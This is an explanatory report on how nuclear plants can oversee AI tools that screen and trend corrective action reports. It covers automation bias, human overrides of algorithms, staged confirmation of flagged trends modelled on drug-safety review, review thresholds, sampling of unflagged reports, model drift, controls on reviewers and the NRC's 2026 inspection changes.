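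The paper turns this into a simple model in which an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the problems and the AI finds 65 percent. If the engineer reads the AI's list first, the first three effects multiply her ability to find anything else by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, reducing it to 0.168 of its usual level. A 40 percent schedule cut multiplies it by another 0.6, so she finds only 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9 percent, of the problems the AI missed. Together they find 65 + (0.09 × 35), or about 68 percent, which is less than the engineer finds alone. If she works first and the AI then looks for what she missed, they find about 90 percent in the model.

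Siddique chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. The comparison also reduces the engineer's time when the AI goes first, but not when she goes first. Applying his formulas to both cases gives a different result.

| Share of problems found | Full time | 40 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| AI goes first | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer goes first | 90% | 67% |

In this model, engineers do much better when they analyse the problem before seeing the tool's advice, provided they have the full time. The advantage comes from their own analysis, so it disappears on the shorter schedule. A plant that asks engineers to think first but shortens their schedule by the time the tool saves would gain nothing from having them do so.

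The result also depends on how good the AI is. By the model's formula, the AI-first arrangement matches the engineer alone once the AI finds about 84 percent of the problems. Siddique gives 74 percent, but that doesn't follow from his own numbers. A randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. That fits the model if the AI was strong enough, but the trial doesn't show what happens to problems that a strong AI misses.

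### Overriding good advice

In Everett's trial, doctors working with the AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. One likely reason is that people also reject correct advice. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had answered wrongly failed to adopt the model's correct answer about 36 percent of the time.

In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) studied a pilot in which a large American city used two algorithms to choose restaurants for health inspections. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other also used reviews and other data from Yelp. In early 2016, inspectors listed the restaurants they planned to visit. The city mixed their top choices with the algorithms' top choices in random order and asked the inspectors to work down the combined list.

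Restaurants that only the inspectors had chosen averaged 6.8 points of violations, weighted by seriousness. Those that the algorithms had chosen averaged about five points more, and the simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one. But the inspectors visited 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, compared with 27 to 29 percent of those that only one algorithm had ranked highly. They therefore lost much of the gain from better predictions.

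Inspectors may know things that an algorithm doesn't, so the researchers looked for other benefits of the overrides. Inspectors said that the list ignored travel distance, but they often passed over an algorithm's choice that was closer than their next stop. The restaurants they chose instead were not significantly more overdue for inspection, and those restaurants' violations were no more serious. Inspectors probably weren't acting on a dislike of algorithms, because the city hadn't told them that algorithms had produced the extra names. They may have relied on rules of thumb, such as favoring older businesses and seafood restaurants. The published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), likewise concludes that overrides partly served other objectives but didn't improve outcomes.

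Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the others were. Past violations may also partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat every override as proof of good judgment. An engineer who dismisses a flag on the feedwater pump may know that a mechanic replaced the seal last week, or may just believe that this kind of pump never gives trouble.

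### What a reviewer needs in order to decide

Suppose the tool rates the oil leak as minor and proposes to close the report. The engineer who reviews it needs time to check the suggestion and evidence that doesn't come from the tool, such as the oil level in the bearing housing. An explanation or citation can help her find that evidence, but it can also make a wrong rating more convincing. In the nuclear scenario in Skitka's research, people used conflicting evidence sensibly when they didn't have to look for it, which suggests putting the oil level next to the rating.

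The evidence is useful only if she can interpret it. She has to know how quickly this bearing would fail without oil, and she is more likely to know if she still assesses some leaks without the tool.

She also needs the authority to disagree, in practice as well as on paper. Stein warns that rules requiring independent review won't be enough if schedule pressure or the risk to their reputations discourages people from challenging the tool. His example is the American Patriot missile system. In 2003 it classified a British and an American aircraft as threats, and its operators shot them down, killing three people. A later analysis put much of the blame on training and an organizational culture that had not taught operators to verify the classification. Those operators had very little time, but an engineer with a week to spare can also be reluctant to hold up a restart over a leak that the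 software has classified as minor.

A reviewer with this authority must also give reasons. If the engineer raises the leak's rating because the oil level has dropped since yesterday, a colleague can check the reading. She may also be right to raise it because the pump has always worried her, but the restaurant inspectors presumably trusted their own lists in much the same way.

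## From flag to corrective action: design choices that limit wasted effort

A reviewer needs time to find good reasons for dismissing a flag. How much time she has depends on how many flags reach her and how much work the plant starts before she finishes looking.

Suppose a tool checks 500 trend codes at the end of October and flags the one for valve faults. The code has averaged four reports a month for two years, and this month it has 14. The maintenance manager could order inspections that afternoon, or first ask for checks that would take a few hours of work but delay the inspections by about a week.

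### The stages of drug-safety review

Europe's drug regulators face a similar choice more than a thousand times a year. The process starts with a *signal*, which the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines as information that suggests a medicine may have a new effect, or that a known effect has changed, and that justifies checking. The checking then proceeds in stages.

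| Stage | What drug regulators do | Equivalent for the valve reports |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Look for signals in reports, studies and the literature | The tool flags the count |
| Validation | Check whether the existing records justify further analysis | An engineer reads the reports and checks their coding |
| Confirmation | Decide within 30 days whether the EU's safety committee should take up the signal | A supervisor decides whether to open an investigation |
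| Prioritization | Decide whether to assess the signal fully, and how soon | The plant ranks the investigation against other work |
| Assessment | Weigh all available data, usually with two months for companies to supply it and two for the committee | Engineers look for a common cause |
| Recommendation | Change the product information, ask for a study or continue routine monitoring | The plant orders corrective actions or closes the matter |

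"Confirmation" here means only that the committee should look into the harm, not that the medicine caused it. The official in charge can decline to confirm if another procedure already covers the problem, or if an earlier review examined it and little new evidence has appeared since. A plant could save work by asking the same questions, because a flagged trend may concern a fault that engineers are already investigating.

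Each stage takes more effort than the last, and few signals go all the way. As the earlier figures showed, only 33 of the agency's 1,201 potential signals in 2025 had reached the committee. The price is time. At the standard pace, a validated signal takes about five months to produce a recommendation, and longer if the committee needs another round. A plant can move much faster because it owns both the equipment and the records. (The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) scheduled an update of the guideline for this year, after a change in companies' duties.)

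### Thresholds that fit the reviewers' hours

The cost rule bases the threshold on the harm done by misses and false alarms, but this can produce more flags than reviewers have time to read. Using different thresholds for different equipment eases this conflict. The tool in the earlier example handles 10,000 reports a year, 100 of them serious. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 reports concern safety equipment, including half of the serious ones.

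| | Middle threshold for everything | Low threshold for safety equipment, high for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a year | 590 | 323 |
| Hours for a six-minute first reading | 59 | 32 |
| Misses on safety equipment | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Misses on other equipment | 2.5 | 8.5 |

With two thresholds, reviewers spend little more than half the time and miss fewer of the reports that matter most, but they miss six more reports a year on other equipment. The plant has to choose carefully which equipment goes in each group, because a neglected turbine can also put demands on safety systems.

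If reviewers still can't keep up, managers should either add review hours or openly raise a threshold and record how many more missed problems they expect. Otherwise reviewers will stop wherever their time runs out, as with the long ranked list.

A plant that lets software process some reports without screening also has to choose how confident the model must be. EPRI calculates this threshold by dividing the cost of a wrong decision by the sum of that cost and the saving from a right one. If a right decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, the threshold is 2,400 ÷ 2,500, or 96 percent. Processing another 100 reports at 95 percent confidence would save $9,500 but cost $12,000 in errors.

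Estimates like the $2,400 usually cover only direct costs, such as reclassifying the report and misdirecting staff. If a mistake about an emergency pump cost $1 million, the same formula would require 99.99 percent confidence. A plant would need tens of thousands of similar reports to show that a model's scores are reliable at that level. EPRI expects plants to keep having people review highly critical reports, and expects some to use time saved elsewhere to discuss them.

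EPRI also recommends starting much higher than the calculated threshold and moving down as evidence accumulates, because confidence scores are usually somewhat off and one conspicuous error can destroy trust in the system. Utility G showed its model's suggestions to screeners for about a year before letting the first 10 percent of reports bypass them. The tool saves little time during such a year. If a tool only flags reports, the cautious approach is the opposite, and the plant should start with a low threshold and raise it once reviewers know what they would miss.

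### Counting faults instead of reports

Three of the 14 valve reports repeat faults that an earlier shift had reported, so there are 11 separate faults. That is still above the three-sigma limit of ten, so the flag remains, but merging duplicates often removes a flag.

Duplicate and follow-up reports can greatly inflate case counts. The European Medicines Agency received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, but they concerned about 1.1 million cases, so counting reports would have overstated the number of cases by 56 percent. Finding duplicates also takes effort. The agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates that year.

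A plant has to merge duplicates in the earlier months as well, using the same method. The number of merged records the agency created doubled in 2025, partly because it had changed its matching algorithm. If a plant applied such a change only to new reports, its valves would seem to have improved. Software can also merge too much, for example by treating similar leaks on two neighboring valves as one. The reviewer should therefore be able to open all 14 original reports and separate any that don't belong together.

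### What to show beside the flag

A chart with a sharp rise gives the reviewer little to question. Suppose the valve flag comes with this information instead.

| Item | Valve flag |
|---|---|
| Source records | Links to 14 reports, merged into 11 faults |
| Comparison period | Previous 24 months, averaging 4 faults a month |
| Search | 500 codes checked; if all were stable and averaged 4, chance would push about 1.4 of them this high |
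| Uncertainty | 95 percent interval for the current rate: 5.5 to 19.7 faults a month |
| Recent changes | "Mechanical Maintenance B" became "Valve Maintenance One" on October 1 |

The number of codes the tool checked matters. A count of 11 has only a 0.3 percent chance of occurring in any one stable code, but when the tool checks 500 codes, a result that unlikely could easily occur by chance in at least one of them.

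EPRI uses this change of name as an example of how an ordinary reorganization can make a classifier's predictions wrong. Reviewers can see such changes only if somebody records them. Utility G added notes to its plant procedures so that anyone revising a procedure learns which automated system it affects and notifies that system's owner. A plant could use the same notices to fill in the last row of the table.

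EPRI recommends that corrective action software at least mark the records that a model produced. Showing the model's confidence is better, though more expensive. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also suggest that users may need displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance. The evidence that such displays prevent wasted work is indirect. In the dermatology study, physicians resisted wrong advice much better when they saw that the cited sources didn't support it. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a report labelled "valve" and finds that it describes a pump can see that the report doesn't support the label.

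### Confirming the trend

Waiting another month before investigating removes most trends that come from chance, but it also removes some real ones. If the true rate is still four a month, November's count has only a 5 percent chance of reaching eight, so a plant that investigates only after a second month of eight or more will drop about 95 percent of its chance trends. If the rate has doubled to eight, the plant will drop the real trend 45 percent of the time.

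Plant staff can't detect a change in coding by checking later data of the same kind. If the classifier has started giving the valve code to reports about other equipment, November's count will also be high, and staff will think they have confirmed the trend. To find this error, they need a source that doesn't depend on the codes, such as tests of how quickly the valves open.

A physical mechanism can also support a trend. For example, a new type of packing, the material that seals a valve's moving stem, might grip the stem too tightly and slow the valve down. The European Medicines Agency lists a plausible mechanism among the evidence for a signal, along with cases in which the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the medicine or returned when they resumed it. Engineers could run a similar test by refitting the old packing in one valve and timing the valve again. An untested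 mechanism is weaker evidence, because an experienced engineer can think of one for almost any trend.

### A watch list with dates

Some trends are too worrying to dismiss even though the evidence is too weak to justify an investigation. The European Medicines Agency continues to monitor such signals. Its guideline recommends screening the database for each medicine at least every six months, and more often for most medicines listed for additional monitoring.

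Each entry on a plant's watch list needs a person responsible for it, a review date and a result, chosen in advance, that would start an investigation. Without a fixed date, even a stable fault code will eventually reach the threshold by chance. A stable code that averages four faults a month has a 5 percent chance of reaching eight in any given month, but a 47 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. If the plant watches such codes until they reach eight, it will investigate nearly half of them within a year even though their underlying fault rates haven't changed. The valve entry could instead read: "Review on December 1. Investigate if November has eight or more faults; otherwise remove."

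Dates also keep the list short. If the plant adds five trends a month and keeps each for three months, the list settles at 15 entries, which an engineer can review in an afternoon. If nobody removes any, it grows by 60 a year and people will probably stop reading it.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Reading the valve reports takes about an hour. Opening one valve takes a day's work, puts the valve out of service and may damage it. The plant should therefore read the reports first, then investigate, and take equipment apart last.

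Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, uses this order for software that warns when a hospital patient may soon deteriorate. *What do we do after the pilot is done* describes how Kaiser removed the warnings from frontline clinicians' screens and sent them to a remote team of nurses, staffed around the clock. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart before contacting the hospital's rapid response nurse. The two review the case together, and the hospital nurse then consults a doctor. The program handles about 16,000 alerts a year in 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital per day.

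*Real time in hospital alerts*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, reports 16 percent lower mortality among 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold than among 28,462 who would have reached it if the system had been running. This result reflects the effect of the whole program, including the response teams, so it can't show how much the first chart review contributed. But it is good evidence that a staged process can work even when a patient's condition may decline quickly.

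EPRI describes some automated systems that deliberately propose more corrective actions than necessary, because staff can remove an action more easily than write one. This is reasonable as long as the proposals remain drafts. If they go straight into the work schedule, planners may spend hours on a job before somebody cancels it.

Staff also need a way to correct the tool's mistakes once work has begun. EPRI suggests making any change to an important field a separate step in the workflow, which catches serious errors but not small ones. Another method is to save a copy of each report as the tool left it and compare it with the final version. This catches every correction but may not show which ones mattered. Some small errors, such as sending a report to a neighboring maintenance team, may not be worth tracking.

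### Urgent reports skip the trend test

Suppose one of the 11 valve reports describes an auxiliary feedwater valve that failed to open during a test. The plant should deal with that valve immediately, whatever the trend turns out to mean. Staged confirmation delays only the extra work that the pattern might justify, such as inspecting other valves. Each reported fault still goes through the corrective action program individually, because the plant has a duty to correct problems promptly.

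Drug safety has a similar exception. Under the 2017 guideline, a company that identifies a problem too urgent and serious to wait must tell the authorities within three working days. The authorities may take protective measures before a formal assessment is complete. They also don't require a statistical signal, and 27 percent of the potential signals the agency reviewed in 2025 came from the scientific literature.

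A plant can write simple rules to route some reports directly to people. EPRI's examples are reports that mention safety culture or come from auditors. Before a report gets urgent treatment, a person usually has to judge whether it shows a credible route to serious harm. The urgent category also has to stay narrow. If a plant marks every fifth report as urgent, those reports will soon form a queue of their own. The European Medicines Agency asks companies not to saturate the urgent channel with less urgent information.

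### The valve reports, false and real

Suppose the manager acts on the chart at once. He orders mechanics to open 20 of the plant's 60 valves of the most common type, at eight hours per valve, and sends 15 mechanics on a four-hour refresher course.

In one version of the story, the trend is false. The reviewer opens the reports and finds that only four of the 11 faults concern valves. The other seven concern pumps, filters and pipe joints, and the newly renamed Valve Maintenance One team wrote all seven of those reports. She puts the team's old name back into them and runs the classifier again, and none of them gets the valve code. The plant had four valve faults in October, which is its average.

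In the other version, all 11 faults concern valves that open slowly. According to test records, the slow valves have packing from a single delivery in June, and according to parts records, 12 of the 60 valves contain it. The manager's 20 valves would include about four of these. Once the mechanics noticed the common packing, they would trace the delivery and open the rest.

| Hours of work | False trend, immediate action | False trend, staged | Real trend, immediate action | Real trend, staged |
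|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reports | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check coding and earlier months | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Search test and parts records | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Refresher course | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Open valves | 160 | 0 | 224 | 96 |
| **Total** | **220** | **3** | **292** | **107** |

These hours are invented for illustration. If the trend is false, three hours of checking prevent 220 hours of useless work and keep the plant from opening 20 sound valves. If one needless opening in 50 leaves a new fault, as in the earlier example, opening all 20 would create at least one fault about a third of the time.

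If the trend is real, staging saves work because engineers learn which valves to open. A manager who guessed the right 12 valves and skipped the course would have needed only 104 hours, three fewer than the staged process. Even if the manager responded this well to every real trend, the checks would save time overall as long as more than about one in 70 flagged trends were false.

### When delay costs more than wasted work

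The main objection to staged confirmation is that each stage adds delay. In the example, mechanics open the first valve about a week later than they would have under the manager's order, and any unreported valve with bad packing stays in service for that week.

How much a week's delay matters depends on what the valves do. If one flagged valve trend in five is real, then for each real trend the checks delay, they prevent four needless responses, which saves about 870 hours. Waiting for the checks is worthwhile unless the delay does more harm than losing those hours. If the valves drain a tank in the turbine building, the delay almost certainly does less harm. If they have to open to cool the reactor in an emergency, the possible harm is so much greater that the plant should start testing them the same day.

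Delay is also hard to justify when the chance to act is about to pass. Mechanics can reach some valves only while the reactor is shut down, so waiting a week near the end of a refueling outage may mean waiting more than a year. Opening two or three suspect valves before restart would then make sense even if the evidence is weak.

In less urgent cases, the plant can take temporary measures while it checks whether the trend is real. It might time the suspect valves every few days, or postpone planned maintenance on the backup system so that it is available if the valves fail. These steps take little work and are easy to reverse if the trend proves false.

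The plant can also shorten the wait itself. Even for the real trend, the checks take only 11 hours of work, and the rest of the week is spent waiting for someone to be free. An engineer with no other duties could finish the checks in a day and a half.

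## Checking the tool and its reviewers over time

The staged checks on the valve reports test a single flag, so they can't show whether the tool still works as well as it did when the plant installed it, or whether reviewers still check flags as carefully. In its project with operators, ONR built mock safety arguments on three claims: that developers have defined the system's requirements well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will meet them in the future. Tests before deployment can support the second claim, but supporting the third means collecting evidence for as long as the tool is in use.

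### Sampling what the tool did not flag

The yield is the easiest figure to track, because reviewers already judge every flag. Staff should break it down by category, since an average can hide a category where the tool does poorly. The tool in the earlier example raised 590 flags in a year, and 95 were real. Suppose 240 of the flags concerned electrical equipment and only 5 of those were real. The yield would be 2 percent for electrical reports and 26 percent for the rest, so the plant could look for wording in electrical reports that triggers false flags and leave the other categories alone.

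The recorded yield also depends on the reviewers. If they accept more false flags, the yield rises even if the tool hasn't improved. A second engineer can check for this by judging some of the accepted flags again without seeing the first verdict.

Yield doesn't measure how many serious problems the tool misses. To estimate that, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged reports. Suppose an engineer reads 300 and finds no serious problems. If 1 percent of all unflagged reports described serious problems, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. She can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. In general, if a sample of *n* reports contains no serious problems, the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 reports.

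Even a rate below 1 percent can mean many missed problems, because it is a share of unflagged reports, not of serious ones. The tool left 9,410 reports unflagged, and 1 percent of those is 94, almost as many as the 95 serious reports it found. A tool that misses half of all serious problems could therefore still produce a clean sample of 300. A clean sample of 3,000 would put the upper limit at about nine misses, which means a sensitivity of at least 91 percent. But reading 3,000 reports at six minutes each would take 300 hours, five times as long as the first reading of all 590 flags.

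The smaller sample is still worth reading because it can reveal a collapse in the tool's performance. If the tool misses five serious reports a year, as expected, a sample of 300 has only a 15 percent chance of including one of them. If it misses 50, the chance is about 80 percent.

Staff can find more misses in the same hours by sampling unflagged reports unevenly. With the low threshold for safety equipment described earlier, the tool leaves about 800 reports on that equipment unflagged each year, and staff could read them all in 80 hours. For other equipment, they might take half the sample from reports that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. When estimating the total number of misses, they then have to give less weight to each miss from that group, because they read a larger share of it. The other half should come from the remaining unflagged reports, since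 dangerous reports that the tool scored near zero will turn up only there.

The engineer reading the sample can also miss problems. If she recognizes 90 percent of serious reports, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 1.1 percent. She may also read less carefully if she knows that the tool passed every report in the sample, so it helps to hide the scores and mix in some reports that the tool flagged.

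### Shifts in the data and changes to the software

At 25 reports a month, a sample takes a year to reach 300, but automated monitoring can give an earlier warning. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish *data drift*, in which the original data no longer represent what the tool receives, from *model drift*, which is much the same as the concept drift described earlier. A new reporting form could cause data drift suddenly if its drop-down menus led people to write shorter descriptions. A model of a pump's normal vibration could drift slowly as the pump ages.

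Software can track the length of reports, the share of unfamiliar words, the spread of scores and the number of flags. The tool in the example raises about 49 flags a month, which gives limits of roughly 28 and 70 on a control chart. If the flag rate halved, the monthly count would usually fall below the lower limit in the first month. The chart couldn't show whether the equipment had improved or the tool had stopped recognizing faults, so staff would have to check by reading some of that month's unflagged reports.

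These figures apply to only one version of the software. If the vendor replaces the model in June, the samples from January to May describe a tool that the plant no longer uses. Freezing the model, as EPRI did before the Ringhals inspections, avoids this problem, but the model then becomes outdated. Retraining can update it, but the three regulators warn that a retrained model may fit its new data too closely or pick up new biases.

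ONR recommends having a way to assess whether a change affects the system's inputs, data quality, model behavior or downstream safety functions, and doesn't expect complete revalidation every time. By that standard, a new model would need far more testing than a new color scheme for the display. Using the same model for a different job also requires a fresh assessment, even if the software stays the same. Since many operators will buy their tools, ONR adds that supplier arrangements need to provide for secure and traceable updates.

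A plant can test a new version of the tool on a fixed set of old reports that developers never use for training. Staff need to read every report on which the old and new versions disagree, because they can't see new misses by comparing totals. Suppose the set contains 100 serious reports, of which the old version flags 95 and the new one 96. The new version may have caught all five that the old one missed, but missed four that the old one caught. If all four concern the emergency diesel generators, the plant should probably keep the old version until the developer has fixed the fault.

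### Five controls on reviewers

Reviewers' behavior can change even when the tool doesn't. Stein points out that technical validation at deployment doesn't measure how people behave after long exposure to a reliable tool, and that the quality of oversight on the first day may not predict its quality two years later. He proposes five controls, though the evidence for them is uneven. He designed them for safety analysts and regulators, but a plant could also use them.

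| Control | What it could mean at a plant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | For serious items, a qualified person records a judgment before seeing the tool's output | Partial: the ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening |
| Uncertainty and limits | The display shows confidence, assumptions and how close a score is to the threshold | Mostly a proposal; in experiments, explanations gave no clear protection against wrong advice |
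| Traceability | Every flag links to the records and requirements behind it | Suggestive: the dermatology study described earlier, which did not assign sources at random |
| Manual exercises | Staff regularly do some of the work without the tool | A proposal; there is some evidence that skills decline, but not that these exercises preserve them |
| Accountability and monitoring | A named person answers for each judgment, and managers track how reviewers use the tool | Mixed for accountability; a proposal for monitoring |

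Stein would require independent verification only where an undetected error could do enough harm to justify it. A plant might ask an engineer to rank every report about emergency cooling before she sees the tool's rating, but let her see the rating first for reports about sidewalks. The software should save her first answer so that any later change is visible. ScreenTrustCAD supports adding AI to readings that radiologists make without it. It did not test whether the same radiologists would have done worse if they had seen the AI's result first, so the benefit of having them read first is less certain.

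An engineer can't practice screening reports without the tool if the plant has dropped the old search software or stopped updating the written procedure. Stein therefore wants organizations to keep the data, conventional analysis tools and procedures that people need to work without it. Manual exercises also let managers see whether reviewers with the tool find more than reviewers without it.

Stein wants the person who approves a finding to be responsible for its correctness, and the sign-off to show who exercised independent judgment and on what basis. Experiments on accountability have had conflicting results, as discussed earlier under automation bias. Naming a person takes little effort and makes it easier to find out what went wrong, but a plant shouldn't count on it to prevent mistakes.

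His monitoring includes blind tests in which somebody inserts errors and records how many the reviewers catch. In aviation, according to Stein, training works better if it exposes operators to deliberate failures of the automation than if it only warns them, though it reduces automation bias rather than eliminating it. That supports using inserted errors for training, but using them to measure reviewers' vigilance in a plant or a regulator's office is still a proposal.

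The measurement would also be rough. If a plant inserts 20 wrong ratings in a year and reviewers catch 16, the catch rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent. The plant would have trouble noticing a decline from 80 to 65 percent. The inserted errors must be as hard to spot as the tool's real ones, and its past mistakes are a good source. Somebody has to remove the invented reports before mechanics act on them, and before they enter the trend counts or the data for the next model.

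Acceptance and disagreement rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 severity ratings and 50 are wrong. One reviewer changes exactly those 50, while another changes 50 at random, correcting two or three wrong ratings and spoiling about 47 right ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 95 percent. To tell them apart, a third person has to check who was right in a sample of the disagreements. Stein suggests that a falling rate of changes may be an early sign of automation bias. It could also mean that the tool has improved, so it is a reason to run a blind test before concluding that reviewers have become less careful.

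### The operator's independent audit

Managers who chose a tool and promised savings from it are poorly placed to judge it. ONR expects operators to combine several kinds of oversight, including self-assessment by departments, independent oversight within the company, outside assessments and peer review.

Stein wants these audits to cover the whole process, not just the software. An auditor would check whether staff hold the manual exercises and whether reviewers' written disagreements contain real reasons or stock phrases. She could also choose the sample of unflagged reports herself, so that the people responsible for the tool can't influence what she reads.

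### The NRC's inspection before and after September 2026

The NRC uses procedure 71152 to inspect how well American plants find and fix problems. The version that took effect in January 2024, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), called for a team inspection every two years. The current version, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), took effect on September 1 and followed one from May. The May figures below come from *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC staff slides by Obadina and Siwy.

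| | January 2024 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | Every two years, about 250 hours | Every three years, 105–121 hours | Every three years, 64–81 hours |
| In-depth follow-up of selected issues | 4–8 a year, about 74 hours at a two-reactor site | 7–9 a year, 90–110 hours | 7–9 a year, 90–110 hours |
| Trend review, twice a year | About 20 hours | 20–24 hours | 20–24 hours |

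Averaged over the cycle, the team inspection has shrunk from 125 hours a year to between 21 and 27, a cut of about 80 percent. Extra follow-up work offsets part of this, so total hours for the three activities fall by roughly a third. The team now has two inspectors instead of four and covers only the corrective action program instead of four areas. Reviews of the operator's audits, its use of other plants' experience and its employees' freedom to raise concerns are now optional subjects for the yearly follow-ups.

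The change is part of a wider reduction in routine inspection hours. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says the agency is cutting them by 38 percent because of better industry performance, advances in technology, a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order. The staff's evidence, given in NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), is that events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and that unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half their rate in the early 2000s.

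Procedure 71152 produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other procedure. Twelve were White, the NRC's term for low safety significance, one step above the Green findings that make up the vast majority. Because none of the twelve came from the team inspection, the staff proposed abolishing it as a routine inspection and moving its contents into the yearly follow-ups, mostly to be done by the resident inspectors stationed at each plant.

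The NRC's commissioners disagreed. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* objects that the count of White findings misrepresents the inspection's purpose, which is to assess whether the plant's own program works well enough to catch problems before they become significant. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that leaving the work to resident inspectors would lose a "fresh perspective". The staff had listed six alternatives in NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*, including the existing two-year cycle. In March, the NRC settled on the smaller inspection every three years in its *Staff Requirements* (2026). The procedure's revision history gives only one reason for the further cut in September, "to reflect a one-week inspection", which fits two inspectors working 40 hours each.

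Crowell's objection is strong, because an inspection of the program can do its job without ever finding a serious fault. The staff's record also comes largely from years when people did most of the screening, so it is weaker evidence about plants where software now ranks or closes the reports.

The NRC has raised the threshold at which inspectors document a problem. For example, a loss of safety margin that leaves equipment operable will usually count as minor. Crowell notes that an unknown share of the problems that used to appear in inspection reports will now appear only in the plant's corrective action program. If a tool there ranks these problems too low, there will be fewer outside records to check its rankings against.

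### What an inspector could find out about a tool

The procedure doesn't mention AI, but its criteria still apply to a tool's results, so repeated failures to rank problems accurately would count against the plant. It doesn't tell inspectors to ask for the tool's threshold, its version history or a sample of unflagged reports. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists periodic testing and monitoring among eight areas where NRC guidance may have gaps for AI. He mentions that a desk guide might suit inspectors, but the slides only make recommendations.

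Inspectors choose most of their samples for their importance to safety, so they have little reason to pick the record of a dangerous leak that a tool has ranked as minor. They are more likely to catch the error during other routine inspections, when the procedure directs them to compare problems they notice themselves with the plant's records. An inspector who sees oil under a feedwater pump and then finds that software closed the report has caught the tool's mistake without relying on its ranking.

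The trend review keeps the earlier version's safeguard against false trends. Under the procedure, inspectors may look for common causes among several findings but should be "careful not to aggregate findings". They should consider whether the findings have similar causes, and whether those causes are a separate concern. Six minor findings about unrelated valves don't add up to a major one, but six caused by the same faulty maintenance instruction might. Software that groups findings by similar wording can suggest which ones to compare, but the inspector still has to establish the cause.

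For some samples, the team also looks back at least five years for slow trends, such as corrosion in pipes. A plant may well have changed its classifier or codes in that time, so the team would need the dates of those changes to interpret the counts.

The staff acknowledged that fewer inspection hours could delay finding early signs of trouble, and that smaller teams might miss hidden faults. They plan to assess the new program by December 2028. The commissioners also ordered a later review of the combined effects of this and other regulatory changes, and allowed the staff to adjust inspections if safety performance declines significantly. Crowell wanted the staff to name, by the end of 2026, the indicators that would show harm. Choosing them in advance would make a bad result harder to explain away, which is also why a plant's watch list needs a trigger set beforehand.

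### What three regulators jointly expect

In their joint paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) ask for more attention to AI than the NRC's inspection procedure does, but they state that the paper is neither requirements nor guidance. They call continuous monitoring of deployed models essential. They also want organizations to guard against complacency throughout a system's life, consider a minimum level of qualification for people whose jobs AI assists, and have training that can change as the AI does.

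They suggest using what an organization learns from monitoring its safety culture to revise the design, which may mean returning a task from the AI to people. A plant that finds its screeners no longer question the tool could let them rank reports without it again, but only if enough of them still know how.

### Who checks a regulator's own tools

Regulators face the same problem when they use AI tools themselves. In the review that led to the new inspection program, NRC staff used AI tools to look for redundancies and overlaps among the inspection procedures. Their paper to the commissioners doesn't explain how they checked the output. The commissioners examined the resulting proposals and rejected the one to abolish the team inspection, but they were judging a policy rather than the software's accuracy. ONR has also been supporting trials of generative AI for regulatory work.

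Stein observes that the NRC's extensive guidance on people and automation is about the systems of the companies it regulates, and he wants the agency to apply the same discipline to its own reviews. The White House memorandum on high-impact uses of AI leaves the required checks to the agency itself.

Outside auditors could test AI-assisted reviews. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NRC's regional offices differed widely in how many findings they issued. The NRC later gave its inspectors guidance and training to apply the threshold for findings more consistently. An auditor could give the same application to several teams, some with the NRC's companion and some without, and compare their reviews.

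Independence also depends on the software. The three regulators warn that the same AI system at several reactors could fail at all of them from a common cause. Similarly, if a plant and its regulator use tools that run on the same language model, both tools may miss the same problems. Comparing their output wouldn't reveal those misses, so some of the regulator's staff would have to read a sample of the original records without either tool.
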